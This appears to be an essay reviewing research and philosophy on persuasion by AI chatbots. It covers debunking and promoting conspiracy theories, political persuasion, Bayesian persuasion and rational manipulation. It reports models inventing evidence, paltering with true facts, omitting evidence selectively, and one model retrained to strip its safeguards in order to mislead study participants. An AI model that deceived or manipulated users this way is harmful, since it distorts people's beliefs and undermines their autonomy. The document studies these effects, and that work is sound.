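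*Dialogues on Democracy* also tested a version in which the model had to tell participants that their belief was false without giving reasons or facts, with mixed results. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, this did not change people's certainty about the specific fraud claims they had described, while giving them information reduced it by three or four points. But on the broader question of whether fraud changed the outcome, the version without reasons lowered belief by two or three points, depending on the analysis, and was not clearly worse than information. It also ran on a different model, which makes the comparison less reliable. Perhaps people need reasons to become less certain of a particular claim, while a firm denial is enough to shift a general attitude slightly, or at least what they report about it.

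### Information in political arguments

Many political questions have no established answer, but facts seem to persuade people on those too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade the participant to adopt a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

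The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions about how to argue. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some well-regarded techniques did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

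Personalisation added only 0.4 of a point on average, and no method added more than one. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training their developer gave them after the initial training were 3.5 points apart.

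Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, which raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In their most successful method, a second model learned from over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 of a point for commercial ones. It made one open-source model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. On Gorin's account, a deployer who used this method would arguably be manipulating people, because it selects replies without checking whether their arguments are good.

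The settings that persuaded best tended to produce more factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, but the interval around it is very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

More persuasive settings were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed the researchers' fact-check. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% passed when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be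 inaccurate. The averages were about six claims and 16%.

The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News. Perhaps models make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and run out of good ones. But under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, a false claim isn't a reason, so a good share of the apparent reasons given in the most persuasive settings didn't count.

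### Weighing reasons and being impressed by them

These experiments are strong evidence that content matters, but they don't show that people weighed it. Suppose the chatbot sends Martin twelve facts about Apollo and he follows none of them closely. He notices that there are twelve, complete with dates and figures, and decides that a chatbot with so much information is probably right. Without the facts, he would have kept his view, as most people did in the no-facts version, yet he didn't weigh any of them as a reason to change it.

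Psychologists often describe this difference with Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model. People who are willing and able to think about a message take the central route and examine its arguments. On the peripheral route, they think less and rely on cues. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the number of arguments among these cues, because enough arguments, even superficial ones, can create an illusion of credibility in a distracted audience.

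Martin's inference has some basis, because a person who can list twelve relevant facts usually knows the subject. The same ability is weaker evidence that a language model does, since it could probably list twelve facts for the other side as well. However strong the inference is, Martin used a conclusion about the chatbot to settle a question about the Moon, and the chatbot never offered him that conclusion as a reason.

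People do seem to be impressed by the number of claims they are given. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with AI systems, including one limited to human speed. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, and feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), some participants found documents more credible because they contained statistics, although the documents gave no sources.

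But people can fail to spot a false claim and still weigh it properly. If Martin reads that the crews brought back two tonnes of rock, he can't check the figure on the spot, but he can reason well from it. The 2026 experiments leave several explanations open, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Each extra claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that answers a particular person's doubt. Both explanations are compatible with careful weighing. Alternatively, people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

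There is some evidence that people weigh the reasons they are given, rather than just being impressed by how many there are. In the concise version in *Just the Facts*, the model made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. If each claim were worth 0.3 of a point, as in the political experiments, this should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.5 points. The estimate was an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from a decrease of 1.5 to an increase of 6.9. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different topics. It's also possible that 18 claims are enough to impress someone who doesn't weigh them.

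How far people were persuaded also varied with how they think. *Just the Facts* reanalyses the first 2024 experiment using a measure of actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs in the light of evidence. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation on this measure, although participants completed it about 12 days after the conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion towards wrong answers to questions in physics, logic and probability. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation, but people who said they knew the subject were not.

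Together, these results suggest that people inclined to think hard are persuaded more by good arguments and less by bad ones, as they would be if they were weighing the arguments. But the two studies measured different traits, and they don't rule out that people less inclined to think hard are responding partly to something other than the arguments.

The remaining evidence is less helpful than it first appears. In *Just the Facts*, most participants whose belief had fallen after the conversations credited facts, evidence and logic, but someone merely impressed by a long list of facts might well have said the same. In the same study, belief fell more in conversations with more factual rebuttal, but also in those that cited more sources and expert opinion, and the two associations were too close to tell apart.

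Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found instead that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, and that logical argument had no clear association with persuasion. Their own sample for this analysis had only 32 people, though an older dataset of 750 debates showed a similar pattern. Many of the debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether social media make people stupid. Expert testimony may carry less weight on these than on factual questions, such as whether NASA faked a landing.

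### An experiment that would tell them apart

To test whether people weigh the facts they are given or are just impressed by them, researchers would need to vary the number of facts and their relevance independently. Relevance is better to vary than truth because a reader can judge it without leaving the conversation. Some believers would receive three facts that answer their reasons, and others would receive twelve. Two more groups would receive three or twelve facts that are true, detailed and on the same subject, but have no bearing on whether the theory is right. For example, Martin might learn that the Saturn V rocket stood 110 metres tall, and that Michael Collins stayed in orbit while the other two astronauts landed. Independent judges would check beforehand that the relevant and irrelevant facts sounded equally expert. The model would explain each fact at greater length when it had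 only three, to keep all the messages the same length.

If people weigh reasons, relevant facts should persuade them much more than irrelevant ones, and twelve irrelevant facts should persuade them no more than three. If they respond to the number of facts instead, twelve irrelevant facts should persuade them more than three, and might do nearly as well as twelve relevant ones. Comparing three relevant facts with twelve would do little to show which explanation is right, because twelve could be more persuasive under either one.

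*Just the Facts* recommends varying the amount and selection of evidence separately. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) recommends manipulating whether people process a message by the central or the peripheral route. Researchers could do both in one experiment by giving half the participants a distracting task, such as remembering a long number while they read. If distraction made people less sensitive to relevance but no less sensitive to quantity, that would be good evidence that the undistracted readers had been weighing what they read. The experiment would need roughly 750 people in each group to detect a difference of about three points, half the size that *Just the Facts* could detect.

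Even a clear result would describe an average, which may hide different kinds of listener. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely changed their minds, while the rest moved a lot early on and then moved partway back. To learn which individuals had relied on the reasons, researchers could later tell participants that one of the facts they had been given was a mistake. Some would be told this about the fact that answered their main reason for believing the theory, and others about a fact that answered none of their reasons. Either correction would make the chatbot less credible, but only someone who had relied on the withdrawn answer would regain an old reason to believe the theory.

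## Does persuasion by argument lead people towards the truth?

There are usually more and better reasons to believe a true claim than a false one. If people respond to reasons, a chatbot should therefore persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested this by instructing language models to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

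In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so everyone's belief could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for one was nearly always arguing for something false.

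In the first experiment, participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards and allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. When told to argue for the theory, the model complied 97% of the time. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

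None of the experiments had a control group, but regression to the mean should matter less here, because participants started near the middle of the scale.

The truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while the arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully.

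Participants liked the misleading model better. On a five-point scale, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.1, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the theory. They also found it more collaborative and said it told them more that was new to them. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they half believed, so the model arguing against a theory was contradicting them. A user's good opinion of a chatbot seems a poor guide to whether it is telling the truth.

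Before the misled participants left, the researchers told them that the model might have used false information. A second model then rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began with a belief rating of 49 for the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

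This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript, and participants had just learned that they had probably heard false claims. Someone who hears a misleading argument in ordinary life is unlikely to get a correction so quick or thorough.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". It was still about as effective against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But when they told it to argue for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points.

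This was partly because the model didn't support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model's effect was 64% as large as it had been without the accuracy instruction, even though the share of its supporting claims that were false had dropped from 23% to 6%.

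A model can raise belief in a false theory while saying almost nothing false. It can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something untrue. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. They also found signs of it in the first two experiments, where the model was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points. The corrections in these experiments targeted false claims, so it is less clear how well they would work against a model that had made none.

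The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for a theory.

| Model | How often it argued for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
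| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations and refused in about 16% of them. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, though the other three models promoted them readily. Models that made a larger share of false claims weren't more persuasive. Gemini's share was about twice Claude's, but it raised belief by less, though the models also differ in many other ways.

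Truth had a greater advantage over falsehood when Costello and colleagues asked what people would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by about nine points, which could be due to chance, and with Gemini it did not clearly change.

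This difference persisted among people whose belief had not moved in the model's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, arguing against a theory may work partly by making people warier of repeating it. But nobody posted anything, and participants may also have wanted to look responsible to the researchers.

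### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The participants in these experiments weren't paid to be right, and most people can't easily check a conspiracy theory. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered quiz questions with definite answers and were paid for accuracy. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a partner. The partner was either an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a person who could earn money by persuading them. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

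People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. Claude argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so participants paired with it got about 69% right overall, slightly less than people who had no help. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, truthful persuasion also raised accuracy and deceptive persuasion lowered it.

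Participants chose the wrong answer less than half the time even when Claude argued for it, and they became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The rate at which they accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the rate for its right answers did not clearly fall. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%.

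Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after seeing that it was unreliable. But to see this, they had to recognise wrong answers, and people who ask a chatbot about a subject because they know little about it often can't do that.

### How true statements can mislead

True statements can lead a careful listener to a false conclusion, as a small calculation shows. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a proposed bypass would shorten journeys through her town, and starts out thinking it 50% likely. There are ten relevant, independent facts, of which five suggest that the bypass would help and five suggest that it would not.

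Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ruth would be twice as likely to come across a favourable fact, such as shorter journeys in a similar town after its bypass opened, if the bypass would help as she would be if it would not. The reverse is true of the unfavourable facts.

By Bayes' rule, Ruth should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of each fact she learns. She starts at 1 to 1. Each favourable fact doubles her odds, so the first takes her to 2 to 1, or 67%, the second to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the fifth to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Each unfavourable fact halves her odds, so if she then learned the other five, she would be back at 1 to 1.

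Now suppose a campaigner for the bypass tells Ruth only the five favourable facts. They are all true, he exaggerates none of them, and she gives each its proper weight. She ends up almost certain about something that the full evidence leaves completely open. He could even admit one unfavourable fact to look fair, and Ruth would still be at 16 to 1, or 94%. If he admitted two, she would be at 89%.

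Ruth mistakenly treated the facts as if she had come across them by chance. She should have asked how likely she was to hear these five facts from this campaigner if the bypass would help, and how likely if it would not. If he would have shown her five favourable facts either way, the two probabilities are equal, so the likelihood ratio of his whole presentation is 1 and Ruth should stay at 50%. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves the general result that a rational listener learns nothing from a message if she knows the speaker would send it whatever the truth.

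This assumes that the campaigner could have found five favourable facts in either case. If there were only ten facts to find, and each had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right answer, he would find at least five favourable ones about 92% of the time if the bypass would help, but only 21% of the time if it would not. Finding five would then be evidence for the bypass, enough to raise Ruth's confidence that it would help to about 81%. But if he had hundreds of facts to choose from, he could almost certainly find five for either side. A language model is probably in that position on most disputed questions, so its five good points are very weak evidence of which side is right.

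The same thing can happen when the evidence is heavily one-sided. Mitchell and Douglas imagine someone who wants to persuade people, using only evidence, that humans aren't causing climate change. He collects testimony from the few well-qualified scientists who doubt that humans are the cause, various measurements, and details of how the climate changed before humans existed. Climate scientists would point to the far stronger evidence on the other side, but his collection could impress a layperson. If it persuades her, he has met all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion.

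### The prosecutor and the rational judge

Ruth could protect herself better if she knew exactly how the campaigner had chosen his facts. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can sometimes get what he wants even from a perfectly rational listener who knows his method.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he chose to investigate and why.

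If the prosecutor didn't investigate, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If his investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. She then considers conviction and acquittal equally good, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that in this case she does what the prosecutor wants. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

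The judge holds no mistaken beliefs. Half of the people she convicts are guilty, as she thinks, and the 40 she acquits are all innocent. But the prosecutor has given her just enough information to get the convictions he wants, and the investigation hasn't made her decisions more accurate. She decides correctly in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

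The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide what he finds. If he could hide the results he disliked, the judge would have less reason to trust the ones he reported. According to Little, models in which the persuader commits to a method in advance are probably not well suited to explaining most political campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. A chatbot's deployer does commit to something in advance, since it writes the model's instructions before the conversation starts. But users usually can't read those instructions, so their position is more like Ruth's than the judge's.

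### When withholding evidence is manipulation

Ruth's campaigner might defend himself by saying that he sincerely believes in the bypass and told her nothing false. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that this isn't always a good defence. In his example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him.

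Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It has five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of true information that the other person might count as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

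Breakey gives three main reasons why this is wrong, all based on autonomy. Bob agreed to a discussion, but he presumably wanted to hear whatever he would have found relevant, so he hasn't consented to what Anna is doing. Anna also fails to respect his ability to reason, because she assumes he would draw the wrong conclusion from the facts when she could tell him them and explain why they don't matter. And if Bob bases decisions on his new belief, those decisions are less fully his own.

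Withholding evidence can also cause practical problems. Bob doesn't know the full case for or against his new belief, so he may drop it and stop trusting Anna when he learns what she left out. If Anna is mistaken, she also loses a chance for Bob to correct her. Breakey allows that withholding evidence could be justified in rare, urgent cases where the stakes are very high, but not just because it leads someone to a true belief.

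Breakey doesn't require a persuader to mention everything. It isn't rational manipulation to put the strongest points first, to run out of time, or to leave out something the other person already knows. But a long conversation gives a persuader time to deal with objections, and lack of time seems an especially weak excuse for a chatbot. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, the models wrote an average of about 2,600 words per conversation, which left plenty of room to include a few facts that weakened their case.

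Someone can also use true statements to argue for a claim she knows is false. Mitchell and Douglas describe Charles, who wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is unexpectedly closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the sign in its window says so, that it is a weekday, and that he has spoken to several regular customers today who didn't mention a closure. All of this is true, and Charles reasonably concludes that the shop is open.

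Daphne doesn't meet Breakey's second condition, because she knows her conclusion is false. Her conversation with Charles still counts as rational persuasion on Mitchell and Douglas's definition, but it is closer to ordinary deception and seems worse than what Anna does, since Anna wants Bob to believe something she thinks is true. A deployer might resemble either of them, depending on whether it believes what its chatbot is arguing for, and the user may find it hard to tell which.

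Mitchell and Douglas also discuss the philosopher Claudia Mills's example of a politician who tells each audience only what it wants to hear. In a conservative blue-collar area, he talks about jobs but doesn't mention his support for gay rights. When he meets a gay and lesbian lobbying group, he talks about gay rights but not about his plan to cut government spending on AIDS research. He mentions the cuts only at a rally of voters who care about the deficit.

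Mills thinks this is acceptable, since a politician can't discuss every policy at every event and may as well talk about what matters most to his audience. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the lobbying group may care about AIDS research as much as gay rights, but the politician keeps quiet about the cuts because mentioning them would lose him votes. His listeners may assume that he has nothing important to say on the subject, and he arguably treats them as tools for winning the election.

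Breakey is more lenient on politicians because people generally expect them to promote their own side. Whether this politician manipulates anybody therefore depends largely on what his audiences expect. A voter who expects a sales pitch can look up the rest of his programme, but one who thinks she has heard everything relevant to her has no reason to.

### Openness and opponents

An obvious objection to calling selective argument manipulation is that respectable advocates do it all the time. A defence lawyer doesn't volunteer evidence against her client, and nobody thinks she is manipulating the jury. But jurors have two protections that Bob lacks. They know the lawyer is arguing for one side, and they also hear from a prosecutor who tries to show what is wrong with her case.

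Breakey's fifth condition covers the first protection. People may expect one-sidedness because they have been told about it, because of the speaker's job, or because the speaker is obviously trying to win. They can then discount what they hear or look elsewhere, though they may not know what is missing or how much it matters. This protection seems to work only partly. Participants in the quiz experiments knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", yet Claude's deceptive arguments reduced their accuracy by 15 points. Conspiracy believers also changed their minds about as much when they were told that an AI would try to persuade them.

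An opponent can tell listeners what a persuader left out. If someone gave Ruth the other five facts about the bypass, she would return to 50% without having to guess how the campaigner had chosen his facts. The second protection therefore seems more valuable, though it isn't perfect either.

Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, who told some people about a petition rejecting human-caused climate change, with 31,000 signatures supposedly from scientists. Others were also told that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change. The 97% figure is much better evidence of what experts think, but on average the two cancelled out. So people who hear both sides can still weigh them wrongly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that having several competing speakers, or a listener with outside information, can lead speakers to reveal more in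 some settings and less in others.

A person who talks to a debunking chatbot is fairly well protected against selective evidence. Martin knows the chatbot will argue that NASA went to the Moon, and he begins by giving his own evidence that it did not. The chatbot can't leave out the rippling flag, because he has just brought it up. He may not know of other evidence for his view, and the chatbot could leave that out, but there is little good evidence that the Moon landings were faked.

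A voter who uses a clearly labelled campaign chatbot knows whose side it is on, and she will probably hear from the other candidates before the election. But they won't be able to answer what the chatbot told her, because they didn't hear the conversation. A politician who says different things at different rallies risks being caught by a reporter who attends both, whereas a chatbot can leave out a different policy in each of a million private conversations without any single user noticing.

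A user is least protected when she asks an ordinary assistant a neutral question, such as whether a bypass would help, without knowing that its deployer has told it to favour one side. She expects a fair summary, and nobody else is there to object. If the deployer sincerely believes in its cause and has the model leave out true evidence for fear that the evidence would mislead her, this closely fits Breakey's description of rational manipulation.

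Many cases will be less clear. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot about savings accounts should probably expect it to recommend the bank's own. But Breakey points out that you may expect frank advice from your best friend about which car to buy, even if that friend sells cars. People who are used to frank answers from a friendly chatbot might also expect them when it starts recommending products.

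Users can also ask the chatbot for the best arguments against what it has just said. An honest assistant would provide them, but a model instructed to persuade might offer only weak ones, which could leave the user more confident than before. Asking a different company's model would be safer, as long as the two models don't leave out the same things. But the user would first have to suspect that something was missing, and a one-sided case can easily look complete to someone who doesn't know the subject.

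## Can offering someone good reasons be disrespectful?

A persuader who tells the truth, leaves out nothing important and wants the best for her listener can still treat him badly, for example by arguing with him at his wife's funeral. Philosophers who think such persuasion can be disrespectful disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different verdicts on a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories.

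### A father's advice

Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that someone can treat an adult like a child just by giving her reasons, which writers on paternalism often assume is impossible. In Tsai's main example, Claire has just won places at several law schools and several philosophy doctoral programmes, and has a month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That evening, he presents her with income statistics, job prospects and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his mind.

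Peter's figures may all be correct, and Claire may need them. Tsai still thinks he treats her paternalistically, because three things are true of him:

1. He acts out of concern for her and distrust of her ability to find or weigh the relevant reasons.
2. He conveys to her that she isn't capable enough of doing this herself.
3. He takes away an opportunity for her to engage with the reasons independently.

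The third condition explains why it matters that Peter speaks so soon. Claire may read his figures and choose philosophy anyway, but she can no longer find out what she would have thought without them. Tsai compares this with teaching, where a teacher can be wise to withhold an opinion of an idea until the students have considered it. If Peter had waited three weeks, until Claire had a provisional view and asked for comments, the same figures would probably have been welcome. Tsai adds that it helps to hedge and acknowledge that the decision is the other person's.

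Claire may not have lost much. She can set the figures aside for a fortnight, and people usually learn about their options from others anyway. Nobody minds being told when the last train leaves before they can check the timetable themselves. The loss seems real mainly when it matters that someone works out the answer for herself, as with a career or a marriage.

Martin's conversation about the Moon hoax therefore doesn't fit easily into Tsai's account. Tsai is concerned with reasons that bear on a person's own good, and whether astronauts reached the Moon makes little difference to Martin's life. He has also had thirty years to think about it, and he presents his evidence before the chatbot offers its own. The conversations that researchers ran in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life fit better, since people were still forming their opinions. Tsai's account would fit even better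 if a chatbot volunteered arguments about Martin's divorce or his cancer treatment.

Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, points out that Tsai's conditions also fit experts badly. Doctors usually do know more about medicine than their patients, so a doctor who believes this isn't being paternalistic, and patients often need help to reason about treatments at all. Thinking that someone lacks a fact isn't an insult, so a chatbot's deployer isn't being paternalistic either in thinking that Martin has never heard about the rod in the flag.

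Fleisje instead argues that pressing patients to consent to something against their preference is paternalistic, but that trying to convince them usually isn't. In one video-recorded consultation from a Norwegian hospital, a patient due for a kidney stone operation wants a general anaesthetic because he dreads the needle for a spinal block and doesn't want to be awake. The doctor is sympathetic but keeps arguing for the spinal block, and the patient finally consents, with hesitation. For Fleisje, the doctor would have convinced him only if her arguments had made him want the spinal block.

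Martin could also give in without being convinced, moving the slider towards "false" because he is tired of the argument or wants to be polite. Psychologists worry about this because it would distort their measurements, but if Fleisje is right, it can also be a sign that someone has pushed too hard. Giving in has less serious consequences for Martin than for the patient, because he keeps his belief while the patient gets the needle.

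### Who distrusts Martin?

A language model may have no attitude towards Martin, and so no distrust of him, but its deployer can distrust him. The psychologists who ran the 2024 experiments don't seem to have distrusted the believers they studied. They suspected that believers would respond to evidence that addressed their own reasons, which is nearly the opposite of Peter's opinion of Claire.

A social media company might search users' posts for signs of belief in the Moon hoax and have a chatbot start a conversation with each believer. The company may well doubt that these people can tell good evidence from bad. If Martin asks why the chatbot wrote to him and it answers honestly, he will learn of this doubt. The company would then meet Tsai's first two conditions, even though the chatbot is polite and every argument is sound.

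*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals because the state is distant from its citizens. A general law singles nobody out, so it is less likely to stigmatise anyone, though policy-makers may still feel superior to the citizens they are trying to protect. A debunking website that anyone can visit has some of the same advantage. The company lacks it because it singles Martin out, and its chatbot then builds the whole conversation around his particular reasons.

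If Martin never learns why the company chose him, Tsai's second condition probably isn't met, even though the company's opinion of him is just as low. Conversely, a user who writes forty words and receives four hundred in reply may feel that someone thinks he is stupid when nobody does. He has some reason to be annoyed, but on Tsai's account the reply isn't paternalistic, because distrust didn't motivate it.

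### Against her will, or for the sake of her beliefs

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion isn't always respectful, but disagrees about what is wrong with it when it isn't. Davis takes Tsai to hold that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. This is close to what Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, calls rational will views, which hold that paternalists wrong people by replacing those people's judgement about what to pursue or how to pursue it with their own.

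Two changes to Claire's story show the difference. Suppose first that Claire asks Peter for every reason he can think of against philosophy, and he gives them, still convinced that she can't be left to decide alone. His distrust might still insult her, but he isn't acting against her wishes. Now suppose instead that Claire asks her family to say nothing about her decision for a week, and an aunt who considers her the most sensible person she knows sends her an excellent article about careers in law. The aunt doesn't distrust Claire, but she has acted against her wishes.

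Davis's explanation is useful for chatbots because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the listener. If Martin says he doesn't want to discuss Apollo and the chatbot carries on, it acts against his will, whatever its deployer thinks of him. The explanation is harder to apply when he hasn't expressed a wish, or when his wishes conflict. He may want to know the truth but not want to hear that he has been wrong for thirty years. And Mill allowed people to press considerations on someone who hasn't asked for them. If every unwelcome argument is wrong, many of these wrongs must be slight enough for a modest benefit to justify them.

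Bondy (2024) disputes Tsai's analysis of how rational persuasion can be a problem, and argues that if it is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. Philosophers usually define epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for the sake of improving her beliefs. This definition fits an uninvited debunker better than it fits Peter. Peter tries to improve Claire's beliefs so that she will have a good career, whereas a debunker mainly offers Martin a more accurate belief about 1969.

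Accurate beliefs may not seem like much of a benefit. If they matter because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism looks like ordinary paternalism. If they matter for their own sake, it is unclear why they should outweigh a person's authority over his own thinking. But giving Martin an argument interferes with him much less than censoring what he can read, so it may not need much justification.

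The definition also leaves out two kinds of debunking. If Martin asks the chatbot to challenge him, he has consented. And someone who argues with an antisemite to protect Jews isn't being paternalistic towards him, because she isn't doing it for his sake. She may still be rude to him, but she needs a different kind of justification than Peter does.

### When keeping quiet is the insult

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that choosing not to argue with someone can also be paternalistic. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David is about to present the evidence against this view in his lecture, but he decides that Rebecca is a lost cause and says nothing to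 her.

Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically because he doubts her ability to engage with his reasons and stays silent on the basis of his own judgment. Galley builds on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that refusing to act can be paternalistic, and that paternalism need not aim at the other person's welfare. In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone refuses to help an acquaintance with his carpentry because she thinks he should learn to do it alone. If she explained this and persuaded him, she would not be treating him paternalistically.

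According to Galley, David should attribute Rebecca's belief to an error, such as relying on bad sources, rather than to an inability to reason about vaccines. Persuasion always involves some distrust, since nobody argues with a person she thinks is already right, but it also involves trust. A family that confronts an alcoholic about his drinking doubts that he will look after himself, but trusts him to see the problem once they have explained it.

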